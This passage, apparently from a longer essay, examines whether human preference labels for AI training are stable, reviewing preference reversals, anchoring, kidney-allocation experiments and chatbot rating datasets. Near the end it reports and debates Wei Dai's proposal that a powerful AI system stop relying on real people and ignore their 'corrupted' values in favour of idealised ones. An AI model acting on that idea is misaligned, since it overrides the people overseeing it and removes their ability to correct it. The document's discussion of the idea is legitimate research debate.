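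They are still a problem for a developer who has both kinds of label and no independent way to tell which is right. The risk may be greater with prices than with ratings. Slovic and Lichtenstein found in 1968 that ratings of a bet's attractiveness depended mainly on the odds, as choices do, while prices depended more on the amounts of money.

### Attempts to make the reversals disappear

The students in the first two experiments had no money at stake, so economists had reason to suspect that psychologists' methods had produced the effect. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) tried to remove it by changing those methods, including paying participants according to their decisions. According to Collins and James (2015), the effect persisted through all these changes. In Grether and Plott's data, it even seemed stronger when money was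 at stake, although economists have since questioned the measure behind that comparison.

Lichtenstein and Slovic had also tried a stricter version in their third experiment, in which 14 men played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. Each man saw every pair three times and every single bet three times. Before the final round, the researcher reminded him of his earlier answers and urged him to reconsider. When the men chose the safe bet, they still priced the risky one higher 56% of the time.

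The researcher then interviewed 11 of them and tried to talk them out of their inconsistent answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing how someone could use their answers to win their points. Two refused to change anything. One participant admitted the inconsistency but said that he arrived at prices and choices by "two different models", both good enough for betting.

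Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the experiment with casino customers in Las Vegas. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that the customers also used different strategies for choosing and pricing, and that reversals occurred even for bets that lose money on average. Experience with gambling was evidently not enough to prevent the reversals.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary starting point

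A preference reversal is easy to detect because the person's answers conflict. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes answers that are consistent with one another but still depend on something irrelevant. In six experiments, the researchers asked people to value ordinary products and simple experiences, such as listening to an unpleasant sound. Before naming their own price, people considered whether they would accept another price, sometimes derived from their social security number.

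This number, or *anchor*, strongly influenced people's valuations. Yet people also put a higher value on more or better versions of the same thing when the difference was obvious. Ariely and colleagues call this combination *coherent arbitrariness*. They conclude that this pattern can create the illusion of stable underlying preferences, and that experience with a product does not reduce it. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes the first decision as "imprinting" a previously malleable preference, and later decisions as staying consistent with it.

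This limits what a consistency check can establish. In an invented example, a company asks two similar people how much extra they would pay each month for a home assistant that deletes its recordings. Before asking for an amount, it asks one whether she would pay $5 and the other whether she would pay $50.

| Privacy option | Asked first about $5 | Asked first about $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes recordings after a month | $4 | $24 |
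| Deletes recordings after a day | $6 | $36 |
| Never records | $9 | $54 |

Both people pay more for more privacy, and their prices are in the same proportions. If each remembers her first answers, she will probably give the same ones a month later. Checking either person's answers alone would suggest that she has a well-defined preference. But if the company plans to charge $20 for the version that never records, one person's answers suggest that it will sell and the other's suggest that it won't.

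The ranking of the options stays the same, as with uniform hypothetical bias, but the anchor would bias a system that has to trade privacy off against money. The company could detect the problem by randomly assigning people different first questions and comparing the groups' average answers.

It is uncertain how large such effects usually are. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) used the same procedure in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak effects on the prices of common goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List later reported failing to replicate one of the original results. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. Other replications with consumer goods have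 mostly found weaker effects than Ariely and colleagues did. By contrast, anchors reliably shift people's answers to factual questions, and a replication across 36 samples found an even larger effect than the original study.

A developer should therefore check whether an irrelevant number changes people's valuations by a large amount, rather than assume that it does. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that people's decisions about lotteries may be relatively stable because they are fairly familiar with risky choices about money. But Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals occurred with exactly such choices. People's preferences about lotteries may change little in response to an irrelevant number and still depend on whether the researcher asks for a choice or a price.

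### Answers from people who have no opinion

A constructed preference reflects something about the person who gives it, whereas a *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. The term comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues report that on several political issues, the correlation between the answers was so low that many people seemed to be answering almost at random. People who have no opinion may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When surveys offer "I don't know" as an option, the distribution of answers changes greatly.

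Suppose a researcher asks whether a care robot should tell a patient's doctor that the patient has started smoking again. One respondent has four relevant considerations. Three favour telling the doctor and one, privacy, counts against it. If each is equally likely to come to mind first, and she answers according to the one that does, she will say yes 75% of the time. If the question mentions the patient's "private life", privacy will come to mind more often and she will say no more often. By asking in several ways, the researcher can learn why her answers vary. Another respondent has never thought about the question and doesn't care. He says yes half the time however the researcher words it, so the researcher would learn nothing about his values from more answers.

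Asking a question twice does not distinguish a group in which some people answer at random from one in which everyone has a leaning but follows it inconsistently. If half the people have firm opinions and the other half choose between two answers at random, 75% will give the same answer both times, because the random half repeat themselves half the time. If everyone has a leaning and follows it 85% of the time, the figure is almost the same (0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%). A reward model could learn from everyone in the second group but only from half of the first.

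Other evidence helps to separate them. Ghafouri and colleagues summarise research finding that non-attitudes do not predict behaviour or correlate with a person's related opinions. They also suggest looking at the content being rated. Someone who gives wildly different ratings to a routine greeting probably has no preference about it, because there is little in it to prefer or dislike. If she does the same with a controversial reply, she may be weighing real considerations differently each time. The researchers admit that the two categories overlap, and their tests of repeated labels in AI data show how common unstable answers can be.

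The distinction between a weak preference and no preference matters for training. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks reply A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. The Bradley–Terry model represents this preference as a small gap between the two replies' scores. But if a group of people choose at random, the model also produces a confident estimate that the two replies are equally good. And unless the developer varies the order of the replies, the model cannot distinguish a preference for A from a preference for whichever reply appears first.

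### Practice may reveal a preference

Charles Plott, who had helped to show how hard the reversals were to remove, proposed another interpretation in 1996. According to his *discovered preference hypothesis*, people have stable preferences, but they need practice, feedback and a reason to care before their choices reflect them. Someone who faces an unfamiliar task responds impulsively and misunderstands parts of it. With repeated decisions and real consequences, she learns what the task involves and what she wants from it. On this view, the early experiments recorded the mistakes of people who were new to the task.

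Experiments on preference reversal give this view some support. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) compared choices and prices in markets and in ordinary individual tasks, with different amounts of repetition, feedback and incentive. According to Collins and James, these experiments succeeded in reducing the reversals. In other auction experiments, people's opening prices produced the usual pattern, but the reversals were worth much less money when researchers used the final prices.

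In some experiments, the two kinds of reversal also became about equally common after repetition and feedback. Lichtenstein and Slovic's formulas predict this if people have stable preferences and make random errors, so practice may have removed the bias and left only the random errors.

In 2003, John List found a similar pattern in a real market. He studied the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to value an object more once they own it. If a researcher hands out two kinds of souvenir at random and then offers a swap, about half the people should accept, because about half will have received the one they like less. Far fewer usually do. List found that experienced traders of sports memorabilia showed less of this effect than inexperienced ones. This comparison alone doesn't prove that practice reduced the effect, since people who are happy to swap things may be more likely to become traders.

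The Las Vegas result is weaker evidence against Plott than it seems. Roulette players get a lot of practice at choosing bets, but the casino never asks them to name the lowest price at which they would sell one. The interviews are ambiguous too. Nine of the 11 men changed their answers when they understood what those answers implied, as people discovering their preferences would. But the researcher had become steadily more insistent, so the men may have just given in.

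Ariely and colleagues' claim that anchoring doesn't decline with experience is harder for Plott to explain. It also suggests testing the two theories by comparing groups given different anchors, because stable answers after practice would fit both. If practice reveals existing preferences, the groups should move towards the values they would have reached without an anchor. If the first answer imprints a preference, practice could make each person more consistent while the groups stayed apart.

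### Practice for a situation nobody has entered

The traders had faced similar decisions many times and seen the results. Nobody has had that experience with a situation that AI developers can only imagine. In Plott's theory, a person who answers the decisive trolley question for the first time is an untrained beginner, so even if the theory is right, her label may be a mistake due to inexperience.

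A simulator can supply part of the missing experience. In the car-racing game that Kazantzidis and colleagues used, users drove inside the learned simulator and could see the results of their own mistakes. This kind of feedback corrects beliefs about facts, such as how far a car skids on grass, and teaches people how to use the rating scale. It corrects values only if people already agree on what counts as a bad result. Bidders in an auction can learn from their losses because they already know that they don't want to lose money. A trolley simulation can show users who was hurt on each track, but not whether steering the trolley into one person was worse than letting it hit two.

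She may still change her mind after seeing several versions of the case. Plott would describe this as discovering her preference, and Slovic as constructing one from more considerations. Without settling which is right, a developer could show groups of people the cases in different orders and check whether their answers converge. If they do, the final answers at least do not depend on where people started. If each group settles on its own answer, the order of the questions has determined part of what the system will learn. This second result is the one Avturchin worries about, in which a person could answer a new moral question at random and then defend her answer.

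Some situations are unfamiliar only at first. A developer can question people who have never lived with a household robot, then repeat the questions after they have used one for a few weeks. The developer should treat the early labels as provisional. Repeating the questions doesn't work for a rare disaster, where the first real decision may be the only one.

### Changing how people answer an AI system's questions

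Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately used the effect of the question on people's answers. They tried to make those answers fit the rule the learner assumes, rather than looking for a rule that describes how people turn what they want into answers.

The researchers first taught participants how a van driving around a grid scores points. It loses a point for each ordinary move, gains a point for each coin, and earns 50 points for reaching its destination. Participants then watched pairs of short clips of the van and said which they preferred. The researchers compared two rules for judging a clip. Under the *partial return* rule, the better clip is the one in which the van scores more points. Under the *regret* rule, it is the one in which the van gives up fewer of the points it could still have earned.

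The rules can rank the same two vans differently. Suppose both vans start five moves from the destination. One drives three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, so it has −1 point. The other drives three moves towards the destination and has −3 points. The first van wins under partial return. But it is now eight moves away and, ignoring any further coins, can finish with at most 42 points. The second van can finish with 46, so it wins under regret.

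The researchers tried showing people each clip's partial return or regret, training them to apply one of the rules, and changing only the wording of the question. Each time, a control group labelled clips without the change.

| Change | Intended rule | Labels that fit the rule, control group | Labels that fit the rule, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display partial return | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
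| Display regret | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people to use partial return | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train people to use regret | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Ask "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Ask "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The display changed people's labels substantially even though the researchers never told them to use it. Training also carried over to a different game with a spaceship, but only for partial return, where agreement rose from 60% to 86%. The wording about immediate outcomes had a smaller effect, and the wording about decision-making had no detectable effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to push people towards a third rule significantly pushed them towards regret instead.

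The training and wording experiments were small, with nine or ten people in each group. The researchers discarded data from 33 of the 60 people in the wording experiment, mostly because those people had not understood the task or paid attention. Each person labelled about 50 pairs, so a few people with unusual habits could have changed the percentages a lot.

Labels that follow a rule are useful to a learner that assumes the same rule. In most conditions, reward functions learned from the influenced labels led to near-optimal driving more often. The researchers could check this because they had written the scoring system themselves.

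Conformity didn't always help, however. After training on partial return, people's labels fitted that rule much better, but the reward functions learned from them performed poorly, probably because the data were ambiguous. If the learner wrongly adds two points to every move, two three-move clips each gain six points, so the comparison between them stays the same. But each ordinary move now earns a point, so the van does best by driving around forever. Comparisons in which one van reaches the destination early can rule this out, but the data contained too few of the right kind. Performance improved when the researchers added 50 artificial ones.

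People also did not necessarily believe the labels they gave, since someone can apply a rule accurately while thinking that it often picks the worse clip. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those who had learned the partial return rule rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who had learned the regret rule.

Outside such an experiment, the developer does not know the true reward. If a company teaches its raters to prefer the reply with more references, a reward model will fit their labels well whether or not users want more references.

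Participants in the van experiment had just learned exactly what counted as good, yet their labels changed by as much as 27 percentage points when only the display changed. Because they had been taught this standard, the experiment can't settle whether preferences exist before the question. In an unfamiliar situation, where nobody has taught the rater what is good, the wording might affect both what she decides she wants and how she reports it.

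Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting labels under several rules and combining them. Labels based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and labels based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner needs to know which question each label answers, because if it treated a preference for the winning ticket as approval of the decision to buy one, it would learn to buy lottery tickets.

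## How consistent human labels for AI systems are

Developers usually ask a rater each question only once, so they don't see how much the rater's answers vary. Several research groups have asked the same people the same questions again, in settings where an AI system might learn from the answers. Others have compared what people say they want with what they choose or reward.

### Which patient should get the kidney

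Hospitals have fewer kidneys than patients who need one, and some researchers want AI systems to choose between patients as doctors or the public would. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people's answers are consistent enough for such systems to learn from. Participants chose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs per session and took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

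In the larger of two studies, six pairs of patients were repeated twice in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features each time to make the pairs harder to recognise. Three of the pairs were easy and three were hard. In one easy pair, the first patient would gain 20 years of life, had waited five years and supported two elderly relatives, while the second would gain five years, had waited three and supported nobody. Nearly everyone chose the first. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain ten years, had waited longer and supported an elderly relative, while the second would gain 20 years and could work more hours afterwards. People's choices split 53% to 47%.

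For each pair of patients, the researchers calculated the percentage of a participant's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. This *response stability* can range from 50% to 100%. The 52 people who gave at least 300 answers averaged about 99% on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% on the hard ones. Only five of them chose the same patient every time in all six pairs. In the smaller study, which had 19 participants and simpler patient descriptions, stability on the pairs meant to be hard was 90% to 95%.

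Carelessness doesn't explain this inconsistency well. People almost always gave the same answers on the easy pairs, and when asked to confirm their choices, they changed fewer than 2% of them. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. In the hard pair described above, the participant's unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for her usual one. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain the inconsistency either, because one easy pair differed in all five features, like the hard ones.

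The stability of a participant's answers depended on how close the decision was for that person. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers, which gave every patient a priority score. The smaller the gap between two patients' scores, the less stable the answers were, with a correlation of 0.43 across the hard pairs.

This is a problem for a learner because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, answers to difficult cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line between two options. As a learner narrows down someone's weights, the remaining useful questions get closer to the point where she would switch, and her answers are least repeatable near that point.

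Someone who switches may also be indifferent between the two patients, in which case she could pick either one on different days without changing her mind. But the researchers note that her choice still matters to the patients.

### A changed answer and a changed decision rule

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with many more people. The study had five sessions, about two days apart on average. Each had 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. They may be more conscientious than those who dropped out, so the results may understate how much ordinary raters vary.

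The researchers measured response stability with this formula:

response stability = times the person chose her dominant patient / times she saw the pair

A person's *dominant patient* in a pair is the one they chose at least half the time. On average, 6% to 20% of answers went against that choice, depending on the pair.

A developer who asks someone the same question twice will see conflicting answers more often than these figures suggest. If that person chooses the first patient eight times out of ten, 16 of the 45 possible pairs of answers (36%) conflict.

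People changed their answers least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more when some features favoured each patient. In one such pair, the first patient had waited longer, could work more hours and had no criminal record, while the second had more children to support, would gain more years of life and was less likely to reject the kidney. People who weighed more features gave less stable answers, as did people who took longer to answer.

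Keswani and colleagues conclude from these patterns that the changes are not just random noise. But random error would also produce the link with difficulty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose scores for the options stay fixed will still change their answers most often when the scores are close.

A person's answer can change while the rule behind it stays the same, and vice versa. In an invented example, a man choosing between patients gives each one point per year of life gained and three points per child. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two children, for 16 points. Patient B would gain 15 years and has no children, for 15 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point lead means he picks A 73% of the time, so he will sometimes pick B even though his rule hasn't changed.

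Now suppose he decides that a child should count for two points. A's score falls to 14, and he will usually pick B. But a researcher who repeated only a pair in which A would gain 20 years, B would gain 10 and only A has children would see no change in his answers, because A wins easily under both rules.

To look for changed rules, the researchers trained a separate statistical model on each person's 60 answers from each session. They then had the models predict her choice in 10,000 random pairs, and calculated

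model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two sessions' models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

Sixty answers are not many, so two such models could disagree even if the person never changed. Boerstler and colleagues checked for this by simulating participants who always applied one fixed rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer and using the next feature to break ties. In their larger study, models trained on different sessions of the same simulated person agreed on 88.6% of all possible pairs. For real people the figure was 79.6%, only about six percentage points higher than the 73.4% for models of two different people.

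The gap between the real and simulated people shows that the models' imprecision is not the whole explanation. But it doesn't show that people changed their rules. The simulated people never made mistakes, and a real person with fixed weights who wavered on close pairs would also have scored below 88.6%.

Keswani and colleagues then divided their participants at the median on both measures:

| | More stable decision rule | Less stable decision rule |
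|---|---|---|
| More stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less stable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

A split at the median puts about half of the people on the unstable side no matter how steady they all are, so the table can't show how common instability is. But the groups behaved differently. People with more stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 55 with unstable answers but a stable rule kept weighing many features in much the same way. The 153 who were unstable on both measures also weighed many features, but they changed how much importance they gave each one and decided faster than the 55 did.

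The researchers suggest two explanations for why some people came to rely on fewer features. These people may have been tired, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. A developer can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons. The developer would still have to decide which of two conflicting answers to count.

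### What unstable answers do to prediction

Keswani and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict participants' choices, and compared the error rates for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures with those for the 147 who were stable on both. A neural network based on the Bradley–Terry model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable people. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, a small language model trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 predicted every group worse than the models trained for individual participants did.

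Some of this extra error is unavoidable, because even a model that correctly predicts a person's usual answers will be wrong whenever she gives a different one. A higher error rate therefore doesn't prove that the model learned the wrong values.

When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its error for the 153 unstable people grew as they answered more questions. The growth was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions and just short of significant for the second. Constant wavering would make the error high from the start but wouldn't make it grow, so some of these people probably changed how they decided. Growing fatigue could also have contributed.

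The kidney experiments provide little evidence about two of the three accounts of error. No patient received a kidney, so hypothetical bias would not have shown up even if it was large. Participants never lived with a result either, so the researchers could not check whether anyone had mispredicted her own reaction. The experiments provide mixed evidence on whether people have stable preferences to report. People might waver on hard cases because they construct their preferences, or because they have fixed preferences but make errors in close decisions.

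### Four kinds of answer in chatbot data

People who rate chatbots judge whole replies instead of lists of features. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets of this kind. In PRISM, people from many countries chatted with language models and rated the replies from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100.

The researchers propose sorting answers into four types, each of which calls for a different remedy:

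| Type of answer | What lies behind it | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view from whatever stands out | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the reply or the task | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater holds a real view, though it may not be firm | Train on it |

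They also describe four checks. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the options, or ask several questions about the same value. They treat a changed answer to a repeated item as a sign of a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording as a sign of a constructed preference. These signs are suggestive at best, since the kidney participants changed many of their answers to questions they had evidently thought about.

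In the first check, the researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical replies from the same model to the same message. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A third gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message.

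The 44 cases can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also rests on the researchers' own judgment of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They assumed that nobody could have one about a greeting, which made it almost automatic that they would classify all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. Some of these cases may have other explanations. PRISM participants began each conversation by rating replies from up to four models to the same message, so an identical greeting may have received different scores depending on the replies shown with it.

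The wording check used seven pairs of similar requests in PluriHarms. The researchers judged three pairs equivalent. In one, both requests asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one person rated the first version 100 and the second 0. Across the three pairs, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

In the other four pairs, the researchers thought one request was clearly worse. In one pair, for example, the first request asked for a story about children tormenting a cat, and the second asked for the cat's injuries and decline as well. In 8% of cases, people rated the milder request more harmful by more than 15 points.

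This test bears more directly on constructed preferences than the others on AI data, because only the wording was supposed to differ. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. In one pair, both requests asked how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one added "without exploiting them", which gave raters who noticed it a reason to score the two differently.

### Who is left after filtering

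Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests and moves the average rating by about 13 points out of 100.

The 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only half as much, about 6.6 points.

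The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and recorded each panel's majority verdict. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 requests, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Splitting the raters at random would probably also produce some reversals, because small panels easily tip either way when opinion is divided. Without a random split for comparison, it is hard to tell how many reversals are due to consistency.

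The larger problem is that this part of PluriHarms measured inconsistency without asking anyone to rate the same request twice. The researchers grouped different requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided how much a person's ratings varied within a theme by how much they varied across the same number of randomly chosen requests. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings were no more alike within a theme than in general.

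Suppose Ann and Bea each rate five requests about self-harm, three asking for methods and two asking how to help a friend. Ann rates all five 90. Bea gives 90 to the requests for methods and 20 to the others. Ann's ratio is 0, so she counts as perfectly consistent, while Bea's ratio is higher because she distinguished between the requests. A filter could keep Ann and drop Bea, raising the average rating from 76 to 90. This could help explain why the less consistent raters in PluriHarms judged requests to be less harmful overall.

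The kidney experiments give another reason for caution about filtering people by how stable their responses are. Such a filter would remove more of the people who weigh many features than of those who decide by one or two. It would also remove some people who switch their weights and answer quickly. A developer might be right to distrust them, but consistency scores alone don't distinguish them from the people who weigh many features.

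Answers to easy questions are more useful for telling whether a rater is inattentive or finds the choice hard. A rater who changes her answer when one patient is better off on almost every count is probably not paying attention. If she wavers only on hard questions, she probably finds them difficult. A developer could use repeated easy questions to screen raters, and treat wavering on hard questions as a sign that the options are close.

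Checking raters' consistency with repeated items is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Developers can't easily identify inconsistent raters in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would lead to better reward models.

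### What people say they want and what they reward

A rater can be consistent and still describe her own preferences inaccurately. Researchers can test this with PRISM because its participants scored how important qualities such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity were to them in an AI system, from 0 to 100, before they rated any replies. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared these scores with the ratings that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 replies from 21 models.

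The priorities alone do little to distinguish one person from another. Helpfulness scored 90 on average and factual accuracy 89, since hardly anyone wants an unhelpful or inaccurate assistant. The researchers therefore looked at which qualities each person ranked above the others, and measured those qualities in several ways. These included a feature that a program could calculate from a reply's text, and how strongly other participants had perceived the quality in the model that wrote the reply.

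People who gave a quality high priority tended to favour models that others perceived as strong in it, but they did not favour replies that scored higher on the calculated feature. Properties the survey did not mention, such as length, formatting and the wording of refusals, were at least as closely associated with the ratings as the calculated features.

So the participants were not simply wrong about themselves. If a woman says she wants creative answers and a developer measures creativity by the variety of words, her ratings may seem to contradict her because the measure is poor. Chen and colleagues also found that participants' concrete comments were more informative than their general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in written feedback, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more.

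Information about individual people did little to improve predictions of their choices. The best use of it improved predictions by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group's preferences improved them by 1.11 points. People did differ in stable ways, especially in how much they cared about length, but half of them had six conversations or fewer, which is too little data to estimate one person's preferences well.

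In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared how well people's written instructions and their past choices predict their later choices, with real money at stake. The 267 participants chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI system that would choose lotteries for them, and then made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, a person's first 13 choices and another copy her instructions, and had both predict her later choices. The models' picks could determine her bonus, so she had a reason to write good instructions.

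The model that saw the earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones correctly, and the model that read the instructions predicted 71%, a difference of less than half a question out of 13. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions. This result may reflect the task as much as the instructions, because in two of the 13 later questions one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payoff, so a model could often get those right without knowing anything about the person.

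Participants seem to have had trouble putting what they wanted into words. When the researchers had an AI system write the instructions instead, predictions were about as good as those based on the choices. The gap was largest among people who often violated expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk. For example, someone may prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but also prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under the theory she should choose the same way both times.

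About half of the participants were easier to predict from their choices, a quarter were easier to predict from their instructions, and a quarter were equally predictable from either. When Ellis and Huang asked participants which model should decide for them, participants picked the better one no more often than chance.

Both comparisons suggest that a developer should ask about specific cases or specific features of a reply rather than general principles. But Ellis and Huang's participants chose for real money from the start, so the experiment does not show whether hypothetical choices would have predicted their later behaviour equally well. The later lotteries also closely resembled the earlier ones, whereas in a new situation the system has no past choices by the person to learn from.

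### Asking the same people before and after

These five studies measured how well people agree with themselves, with their stated priorities and, for lotteries, with their later choices. None asked people about an AI system both before and after they first used it, so the studies did not measure whether labels collected in advance are valid for a new deployment.

PRISM-X, which Chen and colleagues mention, recruited 530 of the PRISM participants again two years later. The researchers found that training a model on one person's preferences was only marginally better than training it on everyone's. But the first round of PRISM could not show what most participants preferred before they were familiar with language models, since about nine in ten already described themselves as somewhat or very familiar with them.

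A before-and-after study would need comparison groups, because people change their answers even without new experience. Suppose a company asks office workers whether its new assistant should decline meetings for them without checking first. After a month of using the assistant, 30% give a different answer. If 20% of a similar group that never used it also change their answers, experience accounts for only about 10 percentage points. A third group could use the assistant and answer only at the end of the month. If their answers differed from those of users who had also answered at the start, the early question must have influenced people.

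The company could also record what each worker does with the setting. If workers who said yes in the survey leave it off on the first day, that would be evidence of hypothetical bias, as long as they understood what the setting does. Workers who turn it on and then off two weeks later may have mispredicted how they would feel about it, or found that the assistant declined the wrong meetings. The company would have to ask them which it was.

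## Whether people should judge from outside the situation or inside it

A before-and-after study could show how many people change their answers once they have used an AI system, but not which answers a developer should train on. Suppose a woman says she would never want a chatbot to imitate her husband after his death, but a year after he dies she talks to one every evening and wants to keep it. She was calm when she gave her first answer, but had no experience of what she was judging. She now knows what the conversations are like, but grief or the chatbot itself may have changed what she wants.

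### Values far from the conditions that shaped them

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argued in 2018 that human moral instincts, like machine learning systems, were formed in a narrow range of conditions, so there is little reason to trust them far outside that range. He imagines someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that it has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. He asks whether she may shut the game down, and whether it matters if she saves it first or ever means to resume it. If she can't save it, he asks whether it is enough that she could recreate the same creatures from a random seed. He also asks whether she may stop one of two identical copies running on the same computer.

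Ordinary intuitions about killing come from a world where death is permanent and people have no copies, so they give little guidance here. Leaving the game running is also risky because, as Dai notes, it could waste resources that might have created more value elsewhere if shutting it down is permissible.

Explicit principles can fail too. A commenter suggested one from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that what is wrong is irreversibly destroying a unique store of knowledge and experience that the rest of society could have used. Dai replied with a hypothetical universe of two isolated computers, each home to one creature. One creature can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. The victim's knowledge was never available to anyone else, so the principle gives no reason to refrain. The commenter answered that he had only claimed the principle made sense in a range of cases,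 not every imaginable one.

Another commenter thought Dai had the danger backwards, because someone whose theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people is less dangerous if her gut tells her that this is wrong. Dai came to think that instinct and reflection should check each other, though he pointed out elsewhere that both can go wrong in the same direction.

He proposed learning from *idealised people*, such as a detailed computer emulation of a person's brain, living with others in a familiar and supportive virtual environment where nothing strange or manipulative reaches her before she is ready. The AI system's final goal would refer to what a group of such people would conclude after long reflection. Simulating them would take far too much computation at first, so the system would start by learning from real people. Once it was powerful enough, it could work out directly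 what the idealised people would conclude and stop relying on real people.

The Alignment Newsletter's summary of the proposal says that the system should ignore the "corrupted" values of real people if they come to differ from the idealised ones. Dai had insisted in the discussion that the system should not wait for real people to contradict one another, because they could all be corrupted in the same direction. On this view, the woman's wish to keep the chatbot would count only if a sheltered version of her would also endorse it.

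### The people who are actually there

Rohin Shah, the newsletter's author and a PhD student at UC Berkeley in 2019 (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*), objected that in many circumstances he would trust the real people more than idealised ones reasoning from afar. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique, agreed to undergo it, and quickly changed his mind. Hitchens must already have known that it was very unpleasant, but the experience taught him something that the description had not. Shah also argued that if judgment fails far from familiar conditions, as Dai claimed, then a person who has only ever lived in a safe environment is badly placed to judge a dangerous one.

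Dai and another commenter replied that an idealised person could choose to be waterboarded if she thought it would improve her judgment, once she had worked out how to do it safely. She is protected because nobody forces the experience on her too early. Shah accepted this and took back his claim about trusting real people more.

The reply is good, but it gives up much of the contrast between judging from outside and judging from inside, since the best judge is now someone who has been in the situation and could prepare for it. Shah had also noticed that an idealised person might decline to be waterboarded, even if the experience mattered for deciding what should happen to other people. If she goes through with it, the experience may change her values as well as inform them, so her judgments before and after may conflict just as a real person's would.

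Developers can't consult a brain emulation, but they can apply part of the idea to ordinary queries. They could let people try a simulated version of a situation at their own pace, with the option to stop, while preventing the system being judged from arguing its own case. This helps when what people lack is information.

### Experiences that cannot be valued in advance

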